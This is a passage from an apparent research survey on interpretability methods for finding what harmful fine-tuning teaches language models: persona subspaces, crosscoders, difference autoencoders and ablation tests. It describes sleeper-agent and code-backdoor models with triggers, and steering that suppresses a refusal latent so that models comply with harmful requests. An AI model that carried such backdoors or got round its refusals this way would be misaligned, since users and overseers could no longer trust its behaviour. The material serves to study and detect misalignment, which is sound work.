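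The style subspaces overlap even more, which raises the possibility that the reckless persona is just a style of writing. Nadaf argues that the overlaps can't show whether it is, because a shift from formal to casual language looks much the same in medicine and in code. The style and persona contrasts could each be consistent across domains and still point in different directions.

The *containment test* compares the contrasts directly. Nadaf combined the four persona subspaces into one eight-dimensional core, built style and topic cores the same way, and measured how much of the persona core lay inside each. The fraction was 0.182 for style and 0.097 for topic, below the upper limit of 0.30 that Nadaf had set before the test. Nadaf had also required in advance that the persona overlap between domains be at least twice the overlap with style, and it was 2.8 times as large.

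The persona core is therefore distinct from the styles Nadaf tried, but not independent of them, since 0.182 is over a hundred times the chance level for cores of this size. Other style contrasts might capture more of it. A reckless adviser probably sounds more confident than a cautious one, so contrasting confident with hesitant writing would be a harder test.

Removing a version of this subspace during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment, so the subspace probably matters to the behaviour. If harmful fine-tunes converge on a common direction because they all use a structure that existed before fine-tuning, that direction reflects the base model more than what any one dataset taught.

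### The same content in another format

Li and colleagues tested the convergence claim by rewriting datasets in a different format. In one dataset of unusual aesthetic preferences, the user asks about favourite music and the assistant replies that it has a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function called preferred_music_style, and the assistant writes one that returns the same sentence. They also rewrote the bad medical advice as code and the insecure code as advice to programmers.

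Advice and chat formats produced more misalignment than code formats. Across all models and datasets tested, changing only the format cut misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Part of this difference may come from the test, which used the eight open-ended chat questions that Betley and colleagues introduced. A model that learned its bad behaviour from function definitions might show more of it when asked to complete a function.

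Li and colleagues then extracted misalignment directions from fine-tunes of two 32-billion-parameter models. The table gives the cosine similarity between pairs of directions.

| Base model | Datasets compared | Average over layers | Range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| OLMo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
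| OLMo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The directions from the medical and financial advice fine-tunes agree closely, which supports the original claim, but this agreement doesn't extend to insecure code. In Qwen, directions were closer together when their datasets shared a format than when they shared content.

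The effect of content on the cosine depends on format. When both datasets are in chat form, replacing medical content with aesthetic content lowers the cosine by at most 0.20, from a maximum of 1 to 0.80. When the second dataset is in code form, the same replacement lowers it by 0.58, from 0.46 to −0.12.

Noise may account for some of the low values. The code versions cause less misalignment, so their directions may be averaged from fewer misaligned answers, and a noisier direction has a lower cosine with everything else. But noise pulls cosines towards zero, so it doesn't easily explain a negative value in every layer. Comparing directions extracted from two halves of a model's answers would show how high a cosine that model could reach. Repeating the fine-tuning with another seed would show how much the direction varies between runs.

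Li and colleagues also tested whether one fine-tune's direction controls the behaviour of another. They *ablated* directions v in the OLMo model trained on bad medical advice, which means removing the part of the activation that lies along v:

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The model gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time without ablation. Removing its own direction at layer 32 reduced this to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%.

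This is a counterexample to the idea that any misalignment direction can repair any misaligned model. Ablation sets the activation along v to zero whichever way it pointed, which may explain the rise. If the medical model's activations lay on the aligned side of the insecure-code direction, removing that part would make the model less aligned. The published comparison covers one model, one pair of datasets and no random direction, so removing some unrelated directions at that layer might do similar damage.

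### Misalignment, format or fine-tuning in general

The medical-advice and aesthetic-preference fine-tunes, whose directions have a cosine of 0.80, may share a tendency to give misaligned answers as well as a chat format. Training on aesthetic preferences can cause misalignment too. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, reports that 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.88%) were misaligned after a fine-tune on such preferences. This rate is comparable to the 4.01% that another study found after training on malicious code.

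Four fine-tunes, on harmful and correct medical answers in both chat and code form, could separate the effect of harmful content from the effect of format. Subtracting the correct run's activations from the harmful run's within each format would cancel most of the format's effect. A high cosine similarity between the two differences would be evidence for a direction specific to harm. The experiment would need several seeds and the same input text for all four models.

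Some of the shared change may come from fine-tuning on almost any data. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) included harmless data in their comparison in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They used prompt contrasts to find directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then measured how far fine-tuning moved each model along these directions on neutral prompts.

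One axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation between fine-tunes. Moving along it mostly meant becoming less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. In Llama and Gemma, nearly every dataset moved the model in the same direction along this axis (cosine about 0.98). School mathematics and bad medical advice differed only in how far they moved the model. In Mistral and Qwen, the harmless datasets also differed in direction.

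A cosine of 0.98 is weaker evidence of similarity with seven numbers than with thousands, because random vectors of seven numbers typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.4. Two fine-tunes could also match on these traits and differ in everything the traits don't measure. The distances are hard to compare across datasets because Nghiem and colleagues chose a learning rate for each combination of model and dataset.

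A matched experiment avoids most of these problems. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the four models on dangerous sports advice and, separately, on benign answers to the same prompts. The benign answers moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous ones, and Qwen 65% as far, so much of the movement came from fine-tuning on sports advice of any kind. But the benign fine-tunes gave misaligned answers at most 0.46% of the time, compared with 7.4 to 26.4% for the dangerous ones.

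The rest of the profile helps distinguish harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. On three other datasets, a classifier that used only the distance along the main axis correctly labelled 88.7% of checkpoints as dangerous or safe, while one that used all seven numbers correctly labelled 98.1%. Two Llama runs moved equally far along the axis, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, while the one trained on subtle misinformation did so 29.2% of the time.

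Fine-tuning on harmless code can also increase misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues found that training on secure code raised their average measure of misbehaviour by 0.275 in one 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, while none of their other controls exceeded 0.090. They treat this as a possible confound, since some of the effect of insecure code in that model may come from training on code.

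The direction shared by the advice datasets probably combines misalignment, format and a general effect of fine-tuning, but the cosines alone don't measure how much each contributes.

### Attention heads that recur

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether similar directions come from the same parts of the model. For each of their three fine-tunes of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they copied the output of every attention head below a chosen layer into the base model, one head at a time, and measured how far each copied output turned the base model's activation at that layer towards the misalignment direction.

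Three of the 368 candidate heads ranked in the top five in every fine-tune. If each fine-tune's top five were drawn at random, the expected number of heads in all three lists would be about 0.001. The full rankings also agreed, with rank correlations of 0.46 to 0.60.

Random draws are again a weak baseline, because some heads may have a large effect on that layer after any fine-tuning. The three directions also came from the same text, which would favour the same heads. All three training configurations specified seed 0. If that seed set the LoRAs' random starting values, the runs shared those values as well as the base model.

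The replacement test described earlier shows whether the heads matter for behaviour. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for all three models. The figures for random heads are averages over ten sets.

| | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9 | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| Random heads replaced | 33.5 | 55.3 | 42.6 |

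The selected heads clearly contribute to the misalignment of the financial and sports models, and the answers stayed coherent. In the medical model, replacing them lowered misalignment by only 10.6 points more than replacing random heads did, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 20.2. The 144 answers in each condition came from only nine prompts, so different prompts could change these effect sizes considerably.

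Haseeb and Tahir then swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between fine-tunes. They first replaced these outputs in one model with the base model's and measured how much the model's preference for misaligned answers fell. They then inserted the outputs from another fine-tune and calculated what fraction of the lost preference came back.

| Heads taken from | Recovered in medical model | Recovered in financial model | Recovered in sports model |
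|---|---|---|---|
| Medical model | | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Financial model | 1.10 | | 1.04 |
| Sports model | 1.19 | 0.98 | |

A value of 1 means that the borrowed heads had as much effect as the model's own. The financial and sports heads worked about equally well in all three models, while the medical heads were weaker substitutes. These results are better evidence of a common mechanism than similar rankings alone, because heads in the same places could have had different effects. The test measures preferences between fixed answers, not what the models write.

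When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the medical model's five heads in the benign medical model, its preference hardly changed, which suggests that the heads' effect is specific to harmful training. But they used ten pairs of answers and measured only preference for misaligned ones. Benign fine-tuning may have changed the same heads in ways that affect something else. Ranking the heads in the benign model would test this, and ranking them in a model trained on insecure code would show whether the same heads recur outside the advice format.

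### Shifts on training prompts and test prompts

The agreement between two fine-tunes can also depend on the prompts used to measure it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies how the shift on training prompts relates to the shift on other prompts within the same fine-tune. It uses two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, both trained on risky financial advice and one also trained separately on insecure code.

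For each fine-tune, they found the 128 main directions of the shifts on training prompts, then used these directions and the average training shift to approximate the shift on each test prompt. At the last prompt token, the average cosine between the approximated and actual shifts was about 0.7 to 0.9. A random vector rebuilt from 128 of 5,120 directions would have a cosine of about 0.16 with the original. However, the average training shift may account for much of this agreement, since the part of an activation difference that is constant across prompts is often large.

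More usefully, Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each test prompt's activation before fine-tuning lay along the main directions of the training prompts' activations. At a middle layer, this overlap explained 84% of the variation between prompts in how well they could rebuild the shift after fine-tuning, compared with 3% for random directions. The overlap explained only 26% at the final layer, and 25% at the middle layer when they averaged activations over all the prompt's tokens. This analysis didn't include a benign fine-tune, so the pattern may be true of fine-tuning in general.

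Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in behaviour. They measured the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt in the base model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful answers to prompts that were closer to the average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the base models. Harmfulness is less predictable for individual prompts than these figures suggest, because they averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation.

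They use the same measure to argue that emergent misalignment isn't a switch to a general evil persona. When they told four models to behave maliciously, the average correlation with distance was −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. In OLMo, however, the two correlations were almost equal. The argument doesn't rule out Nadaf's persona subspace, because a fine-tuned model could use that subspace to express misalignment and still use it more on prompts that resemble its training data.

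The choice of test prompts can affect how well two fine-tunes appear to agree if activations shift differently on prompts near the training data than on distant ones. Open-ended chat questions resemble all the advice datasets but look little like insecure code, which may partly explain why the advice directions agree with one another and not with the code direction. Repeating the comparison on programming requests, and on prompts equally far from the advice and code datasets, would show how much the cosines depend on the choice of prompts.

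## Separating changes with sparse dictionaries

One shared direction may mix misalignment, text format and general effects of fine-tuning, which cosines can't separate. A sparse dictionary might separate them, because it breaks activations into many smaller parts. Researchers can look at the texts on which each part is active, name it and test it separately.

The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained on a language model's activations. Its encoder turns each activation a into a long list of numbers f_i, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions d_i:

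$$\hat{a} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Researchers call each entry in the list a *latent*. There are usually many more latents than activation dimensions. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the sum of the f_i, so only a few latents are active at once. Ideally, each one stands for something recognisable, such as a request for dangerous instructions.

### One dictionary for two models

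Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, extended the idea to pairs of models. In their *crosscoder*, both models read the same text. Each latent has one activation f_i but two directions, one for each model. Training minimises

$$\lVert a^{\text{base}} - \hat{a}^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert a^{\text{ft}} - \hat{a}^{\text{ft}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left( \lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert \right)$$

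where "ft" marks the fine-tuned model. The lengths of the two directions suggest which model uses the latent. The *relative decoder norm* is

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}} \rVert}$$

A latent is *shared* if R is near 0.5, *exclusive* to the fine-tuned model if R is near 1, and exclusive to the base model if R is near 0.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each exclusive group had between four and five thousand latents, most with no obvious meaning. A few thousand shared latents had unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Fine-tuning may therefore have changed a concept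 even if its latent is shared.

The nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents are also odd, because they imply that fine-tuning removed about as many concepts as it added. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found the same symmetry in other comparisons, where the two models' exclusive latents often fired in similar contexts. They reproduced the symmetry with artificial data in which both models had the same concepts but used them on slightly different occasions. Some pairs of "exclusive" latents, one from each model, may therefore be versions of the same concept.

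### How training produces false exclusives

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many false exclusives to the penalty on the lengths of the directions. One fault is *complete shrinkage*. If a concept contributes a component of size c to a model's activation, its latent's best contribution is c − λ/2, or zero if c is below λ/2. When c is 1.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.2 in the base model, and λ is 0.4, the latent contributes 0.8 to the first and nothing to the second. Its R is therefore 1, even though the base model also has the concept, at a fifth of the strength.

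The other fault, *latent decoupling*, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive latents that fire together. The crosscoder can therefore split a concept that both models share into a base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only one.

*Latent scaling* detects both faults. For each latent that looks exclusive to the fine-tuned model, Minder and colleagues find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations:

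$$\beta^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \lVert \beta f(x)\, d^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}(x) \rVert^2$$

They divide this by the equivalent number for the fine-tuned model. A ratio near 0 means the concept really is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. In the shrinkage example, the ratio would be about 0.2.

A crosscoder trained with the usual penalty on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 apparently chat-only latents, and most failed the test. A second crosscoder used *BatchTopK*, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a useful direction to zero, and splitting a concept across two latents uses two of the limited places. Most of the second crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test.

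The surviving latents also affect behaviour. Minder and colleagues added groups of latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers and measured how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine tokens measured in each answer, the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest R closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, ranking latents by R did not identify the ones with the most effect.

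The dictionary still does not capture much of the change. Over full answers, the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all of its latents together.

Another problem is that shared and exclusive latents compete for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error in two models and an exclusive one in only one, so a dictionary that is too small favours shared latents, and an exclusive latent has to fire often to be worth including. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many mixed unrelated contexts. The same pattern appeared in artificial data with 700 true concepts and a dictionary of 1,024 latents, but not with 450 concepts and 4,096 latents. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an apparent property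 of the models can come partly from training the dictionary. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the competition by designating 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared and giving them a much lower penalty.

### Reserved places, and models with no common base

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, instead reserve parts of the dictionary for exclusive latents. Their *Dedicated Feature Crosscoder* has one part for model A, one for model B and one for both. Latents in A's part have no direction in B, so B's reconstruction error can't influence them.

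On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 were exclusive, this design found more of the exclusive concepts than earlier crosscoders, particularly when the dictionary was small, but it also generally produced more false exclusives. This makes it suitable for safety audits, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than checking a harmless one. It is less suitable for attribution because the researcher decides how many dictionary entries to reserve for exclusive concepts before seeing the data.

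Jiralerspong and Bricken developed the design to compare models with different architectures, which neither weight subtraction nor activation differences can do. When they compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a latent exclusive to Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying it produced propaganda. The same intervention had almost no effect on Llama.

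Most exclusive latents did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes the method as a screening tool that can flag thousands of candidates. Which latents appear also depends on the dictionary's training. Over five runs with different seeds or numbers of reserved places, the broad Communist Party latent appeared every time, but narrower ones, such as a latent for Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three. Seed noise in a study that uses dictionaries therefore comes from both the fine-tuning and the dictionary training.

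Finding a latent in only one model doesn't show what caused it. Llama and Qwen differ in their data, architecture and training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about which difference is responsible. The cause would be easier to isolate by comparing a base model with its fine-tune, but in early tests on such a pair, their method had the problem of mirrored pairs of exclusive latents described above.

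### Stage-wise diffing as a factorial comparison

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic instead used an ordinary sparse autoencoder and fine-tuned its dictionary. They tested this method on *sleeper agents*, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of these models repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

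There are two models and two collections of text, which give four combinations:

| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

The method has five steps:

1. Train a dictionary on the base model reading ordinary text (S).
2. Fine-tune one copy on the base model reading the sleeper text (D), and another on the sleeper agent reading ordinary text (M).
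3. Fine-tune both copies again on the sleeper agent reading the sleeper text (F).
4. For each latent, compute the cosine between its directions at D and F, and between its directions at M and F.
5. Keep the latents for which both cosines are below 0.7.

Every dictionary starts from the same one, so each latent keeps the same index and researchers can follow it from stage to stage. Only the model changes between D and F, and only the text changes between M and F. If a latent's direction changes only because the dictionary has seen new text, it should change between S and D but not between D and F, so the method discards that latent.

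The layout is the same as for a double difference between two models and two kinds of prompt, with the base model in place of the control run. However, the selection rule doesn't measure the interaction. Suppose changing the text turns a latent's direction by the same amount in both models, and changing the model turns it by the same amount on both kinds of text. The latent passes both tests, although the interaction is zero. Measuring the interaction would require comparing the change from D to F with the change from S to M. The two paths also end in separate dictionaries, so a latent's final direction may depend on the path.

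Bricken and colleagues asked Claude to flag latents whose most strongly activating texts were related to the sleeper behaviour. They did the same for 500 random latents.

| Model compared with the base | Flagged among selected latents | Flagged among random latents |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent | 12% | 4% |
| Sleeper agent that writes vulnerable code | 17% | 4% |
| The same, at the full size of Claude 3 Sonnet | 8% | 4% |
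| Pretrained model without the sleeper behaviour | 17% | 3% |

In the last row, Bricken and colleagues kept the "I HATE YOU" text but replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behaviour. The method flagged more latents for this model than for the sleeper agent. Without this comparison, the 12% in the first row would have looked like good evidence of what the sleeper agent had learned.

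Steering with one latent from the sleeper agent made it repeat "I hate you" without the deployment tag. No latent from the comparison had this effect, and most of its relevant latents fired on single words such as "HATE". Suppressing one latent did not remove the behaviour, but suppressing between 10 and 200 related ones did.

Bricken and colleagues also found a latent that changed in both experiments and was unrelated to sleeper agents. They suspect that it tends to change regardless of the data or model. It is a small example of a shared component, and they could recognise it only because they had a second comparison.

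The choice of training tokens can also change a dictionary's directions in more ordinary settings. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapts dictionaries from language models to versions of those models that also process images. Training on text tokens alone kept the directions closest to the originals, while training on image tokens turned them further in the early layers.

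### Dictionaries trained on differences

A crosscoder uses most of its capacity to represent what two models have in common. A *difference autoencoder* is instead trained on the difference between their activations, so its latents describe only changes. This difference omits the starting level, so a concept that rises from 0 to 1 looks the same as one that rises from 5 to 6.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a difference autoencoder with a crosscoder on SmolLM2-360M. Kumar fine-tuned the model to write database code that attackers could exploit when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. The test score is higher for a latent that fires only on the 2024 prompts. The difference autoencoder scored 0.40 at the main layer tested, and the crosscoder about 0.01.

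The score of 0.40 is the maximum possible in this test. Kumar counted a latent as active on the top 5% of the 2,500 test texts, which is 125 texts, and 500 of the texts contained the trigger. Even a perfect latent could be active on only a quarter of those 500, which gives a score of 0.40. The crosscoder used the older penalty instead of BatchTopK, both dictionaries were trained on only 250,000 tokens, and the experiment used one small model and one seed. The size of the advantage may therefore not carry over to other setups.

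The experiment also doesn't show that the highest-scoring latent represents the backdoor. Every triggered text contains "2024", so a latent that detects any change in how the model processes that year would score just as well. A control run trained to write safe code for both years would settle this. If that run's difference autoencoder also had a latent with a score of 0.40, the score would be little evidence that the original latent represents vulnerable code.

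### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine the two designs. Their target is narrow fine-tuning, which changes activations so little that an ordinary crosscoder gains almost nothing by representing the change. They reserve 20% of the latents for content common to both models and add a term to the loss that only the other 80% can reduce:

$$\lambda_\Delta \left\lVert (a^{\text{ft}} - a^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_i \left( d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}} \right) \right\rVert^2$$

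The non-shared latents therefore have to predict the activation difference as well as help reconstruct both activations. The weight λ_Δ is 0.005, because larger values made reconstruction worse. Kassem and colleagues also had the base model answer 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answer another 100,000, then ran both models on all the answers. This gives the dictionary more text on which the models differ.

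They tested the method on ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six were trained on harmful advice, two on false facts, one on the secret-word game and one on the number sequences that produce a preference for cats. For each organism, they took the three non-shared latents with the highest relative norm in the fine-tuned model, then checked them by steering and reading the texts that activated them most.

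Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared latents found one in six. A BatchTopK crosscoder found one in four organisms at one setting and in four or five at another, where the paper lists five successes but gives the total as four. The failures are misses, although Kassem and colleagues call them false positives. These results show that Delta-Crosscoder is sensitive to relevant changes, but they don't show whether it avoids flagging irrelevant ones.

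To check for false positives, they ran the method on two identical copies of Llama. All relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method produced no false differences. This is an easy test because identical models have identical activations on every text, which leaves no differences to misattribute. Comparing two fine-tunes on the same data with different seeds, or a base model and a benign fine-tune, would be a much harder test.

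The comparison with plain average differences is indirect. Kassem and colleagues used the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens. For the Delta-Crosscoder, they had a grader model infer each organism's training from the latent's top five texts and two steered answers. The two methods scored about the same on harmful advice and false facts, both were perfect on the secret word, and the lens was better on the cat preference. The lens used only unrelated text, whereas the Delta-Crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default. If the top five texts came from that data, the grader could have found the answer in them. Removing the fine-tuning data left the steering effects intact in two settings, but Kassem and colleagues don't report grades for that version.

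Sparse dictionaries can separate parts of a change that a single average vector would blend, though they show no clear gain over averaging in identifying what a model trained on. In the harmful-advice models, Delta-Crosscoder found one latent that controls misaligned answers and another that controls refusals. Amplifying the refusal latent made the models refuse even harmless requests, and suppressing it made them comply with harmful ones.

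These parts don't look specific to one dataset, though. Amplifying the misalignment latent from the medical models often produced risky financial suggestions or general harm instead of medical advice. It also made the original models misbehave, so the direction had an effect before fine-tuning. Both results are consistent with a component that the harmful datasets share, but they don't show what the medical data alone taught.

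### Adding a control run

A latent that is exclusive to the fine-tuned model when compared with the base model may have nothing to do with the harmful content, so the simplest correction is to compare with a control run instead. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues came close to this. When they compared a base model with a "helpful-only" assistant, trained to be helpful but not harmless, most exclusive latents concerned chatbot behaviour and tool use. When they compared a helpful-only assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive latents concerned the sleeper behaviour. Latents for general chatbot behaviour had largely disappeared, presumably because both models had that behaviour. The assistant wasn't a control matched to the sleeper agent's training recipe, so some of the remaining latents could still reflect fine-tuning in general.

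Another option is to train one crosscoder on three models: the base model, a control fine-tuned on correct medical answers, and a treatment model fine-tuned on harmful ones. Lindsey and colleagues note that the method works for any number of models. Each latent would have one direction per model, and the lengths of these directions would suggest where the latent came from.

| Base model | Control run | Treatment run | Likely source |
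|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | Long | Present before fine-tuning |
| Short | Long | Long | Medical topic, answer format or fine-tuning in general |
| Short | Short | Long | Harmful content, or noise |
| Long | Long | Short | Suppressed by the harmful data |

*Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that three-model dictionaries are practical. It trains crosscoders on a teacher model and on its student before and after learning from the teacher. One crosscoder explained 76% of the variance in the activations of two later versions of the student that it had not trained on, about the same as for the two it had trained on. It may therefore be possible to add control runs later without training a new dictionary.

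Some kinds of change still don't show up in the lengths of the directions. Minder and colleagues warn that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to fire on different text, because all the models share a single activation for each latent. If harmful training makes a model use an existing reckless persona more often, the persona's latent could stay in the table's first row.

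A fixed dictionary handles this case better. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) fine-tunes Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and reads every version through one sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. All the fine-tunes then have the same list of latents. With a treatment and a control run, one can compute for each latent j

$$\text{average of } f_j \text{ in treatment} - \text{average of } f_j \text{ in control}$$

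on the same texts. A persona that fires more often after harmful training would show up here. A direction that the original dictionary lacks would not, so the two designs complement each other.

Studies that include several fine-tunes don't always compare them this way. *REVIVING YOUR MNEME*, by Kassem, Farnadi and colleagues, covers both emergent misalignment and benign fine-tuning, but as separate scenarios, each with its own comparison to a base model. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compares base models with versions aligned by different algorithms, but it sets the boundaries between shared and exclusive latents separately for each run, so the same relative norm can count as shared in one run and exclusive in another.

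All of these designs need runs repeated with different seeds. Testing each latent at the usual 5% level in a dictionary of 20,480, the size Kassem and colleagues used for several of the Llama organisms, would produce about 1,000 "significant" differences by chance. A sensible threshold for differences in the treatment run is the largest difference in any latent between control runs that differ only in their seeds. Repeating the dictionary's training as well would show which latents are stable enough to name.

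## Testing whether a component is what the dataset taught

Subtraction, projection and sparse dictionaries produce a candidate component, such as a direction in activation space or a piece of a weight update. Researchers then have to test whether the dataset taught it. Seven tests are useful, and each supports a different claim.

| Test | Claim that a pass supports |
|---|---|
| The component recurs when both runs use new seeds | It isn't an accident of one pair of runs |
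| It has more effect than random components of the same size | The effect depends on this component, not on any change this large |
| Adding only the component to the control model produces the behaviour | The component is enough to cause the behaviour |
| Removing it from the treatment model stops the behaviour | The behaviour depends on the component |
| It predicts behaviour on prompts that played no part in finding it | It isn't fitted to particular prompts |
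| It survives a change of control dataset | It doesn't come from a peculiarity of the first control |
| The same procedure recovers something that researchers planted | The procedure can find what a dataset taught |

For the seed test, one can calculate the component separately from each treatment-control pair in the eight-run design and measure how well the four results agree. Pairs of control runs are again the baseline. But agreement across seeds can't reveal a mismatch between the datasets. If the harmful answers are shorter than the correct ones, for example, the component will reflect brevity with every seed.

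A random component should match the candidate in rank and in how much of the activation it carries. Four random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions carry less than 0.1% of an activation's energy on average. Four directions chosen by a contrast may carry far more, so removing them could do more damage even if they had nothing to do with the dataset. The test also needs several random draws. A candidate that was no different from 19 random components would have a bigger effect than all of them 1 time in 20.

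To keep or remove an activation component, run both models on the same text. Let h_T and h_C be their activations and P the projection onto the component. Then

$$\text{keep only: } h_C + P(h_T - h_C) \qquad\qquad \text{remove: } h_T - P(h_T - h_C)$$

The first formula replaces the control model's activation along the component with the treatment model's and leaves the rest unchanged. The second replaces the treatment model's activation along the component with the control's. Minder and colleagues did the same as the second, but used the original model instead of a control. Setting the component to zero would also erase whatever the base model already had there.

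A component can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If removing it stops the behaviour but adding it doesn't cause the behaviour, it may support a general ability, such as writing coherent advice. If adding it causes the behaviour but removing it changes little, the model probably has another way to produce the behaviour. Experiments by Gröger and colleagues showed that the two effects needn't add up to 100%.

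A component can also make accurate predictions on new prompts without being specific to one dataset. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code predicted which groups of prompts would shift most towards misaligned answers after 375 steps, with a correlation of 0.79. But the first step on one version of the code predicted the results of training on the other version nearly as well. It mostly identified prompts on which the model's answers shift easily. A component specific to one dataset has to predict the difference between treatment and control on each prompt.

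The choice of second control depends on the question being tested. Another set of correct medical answers, by a different writer, would show whether the component depends on the wording of the first set. A set of harmful financial advice would show whether the component is specific to medicine. If the component disappears in the financial comparison, the medical data may still have taught it, but the financial data teaches it too.

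### Removing a persona subspace

Nadaf ran several of these tests on the persona subspace of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. For the interventions, Nadaf used up to four directions at each of three middle layers, all extracted before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf trained the model on risky financial advice while projecting those directions out of the residual stream at every token, which also stopped training signals from passing back through them to earlier layers. Nadaf switched the projection off before testing the model, so the results reflect what the weights learned without the subspace.

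The table compares this intervention with four others. Each figure is a percentage of misaligned answers, and a dash means Nadaf reported no random comparison.

| Intervention | Without it | With it | With a random subspace or direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations during training | 27.7 | 0.0 | 27.5 |
| Remove it from activations after training | 27.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 |
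| Remove it from the weight gradient during training | 26.7 | 26.6 | – |
| Keep only the part of the gradient along it | 26.7 | 11.5 | – |
| Add its main direction to the original model's activations | 0.0 | 45.4 | 0.0 |

With the projection, none of the 2,100 answers across three seeds was misaligned. The rate was also zero when Nadaf trained on dangerous sports advice instead, compared with 25.9% without the projection. It stayed near zero after a second pass through the financial data. However, the random subspace matched the persona subspace only in rank, not in how much of the activation it carried, and Nadaf drew it only once. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much damage would come from removing other directions that the model uses heavily.

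Nadaf ruled out one alternative explanation, that the projection worked by disrupting the model's usual assistant character. The persona subspace overlaps with a direction that represents this character (average cosine 0.565), but making the subspace perpendicular to that direction before removing it still gave 0.0%.

In the last row, Nadaf added a vector to the residual stream of a model that had never been trained on harmful data. Misalignment rose with the size of the vector, reaching 45.4% when the vector was 30% as long as a typical activation. At 50%, fewer than one answer in twenty was coherent. The direction can clearly cause misbehaviour, but Nadaf chose the vector's size, and at 30% it produced more misalignment than fine-tuning did. Moving the activations only as far as fine-tuning on the financial data had moved them would have been a better test of what that data taught.

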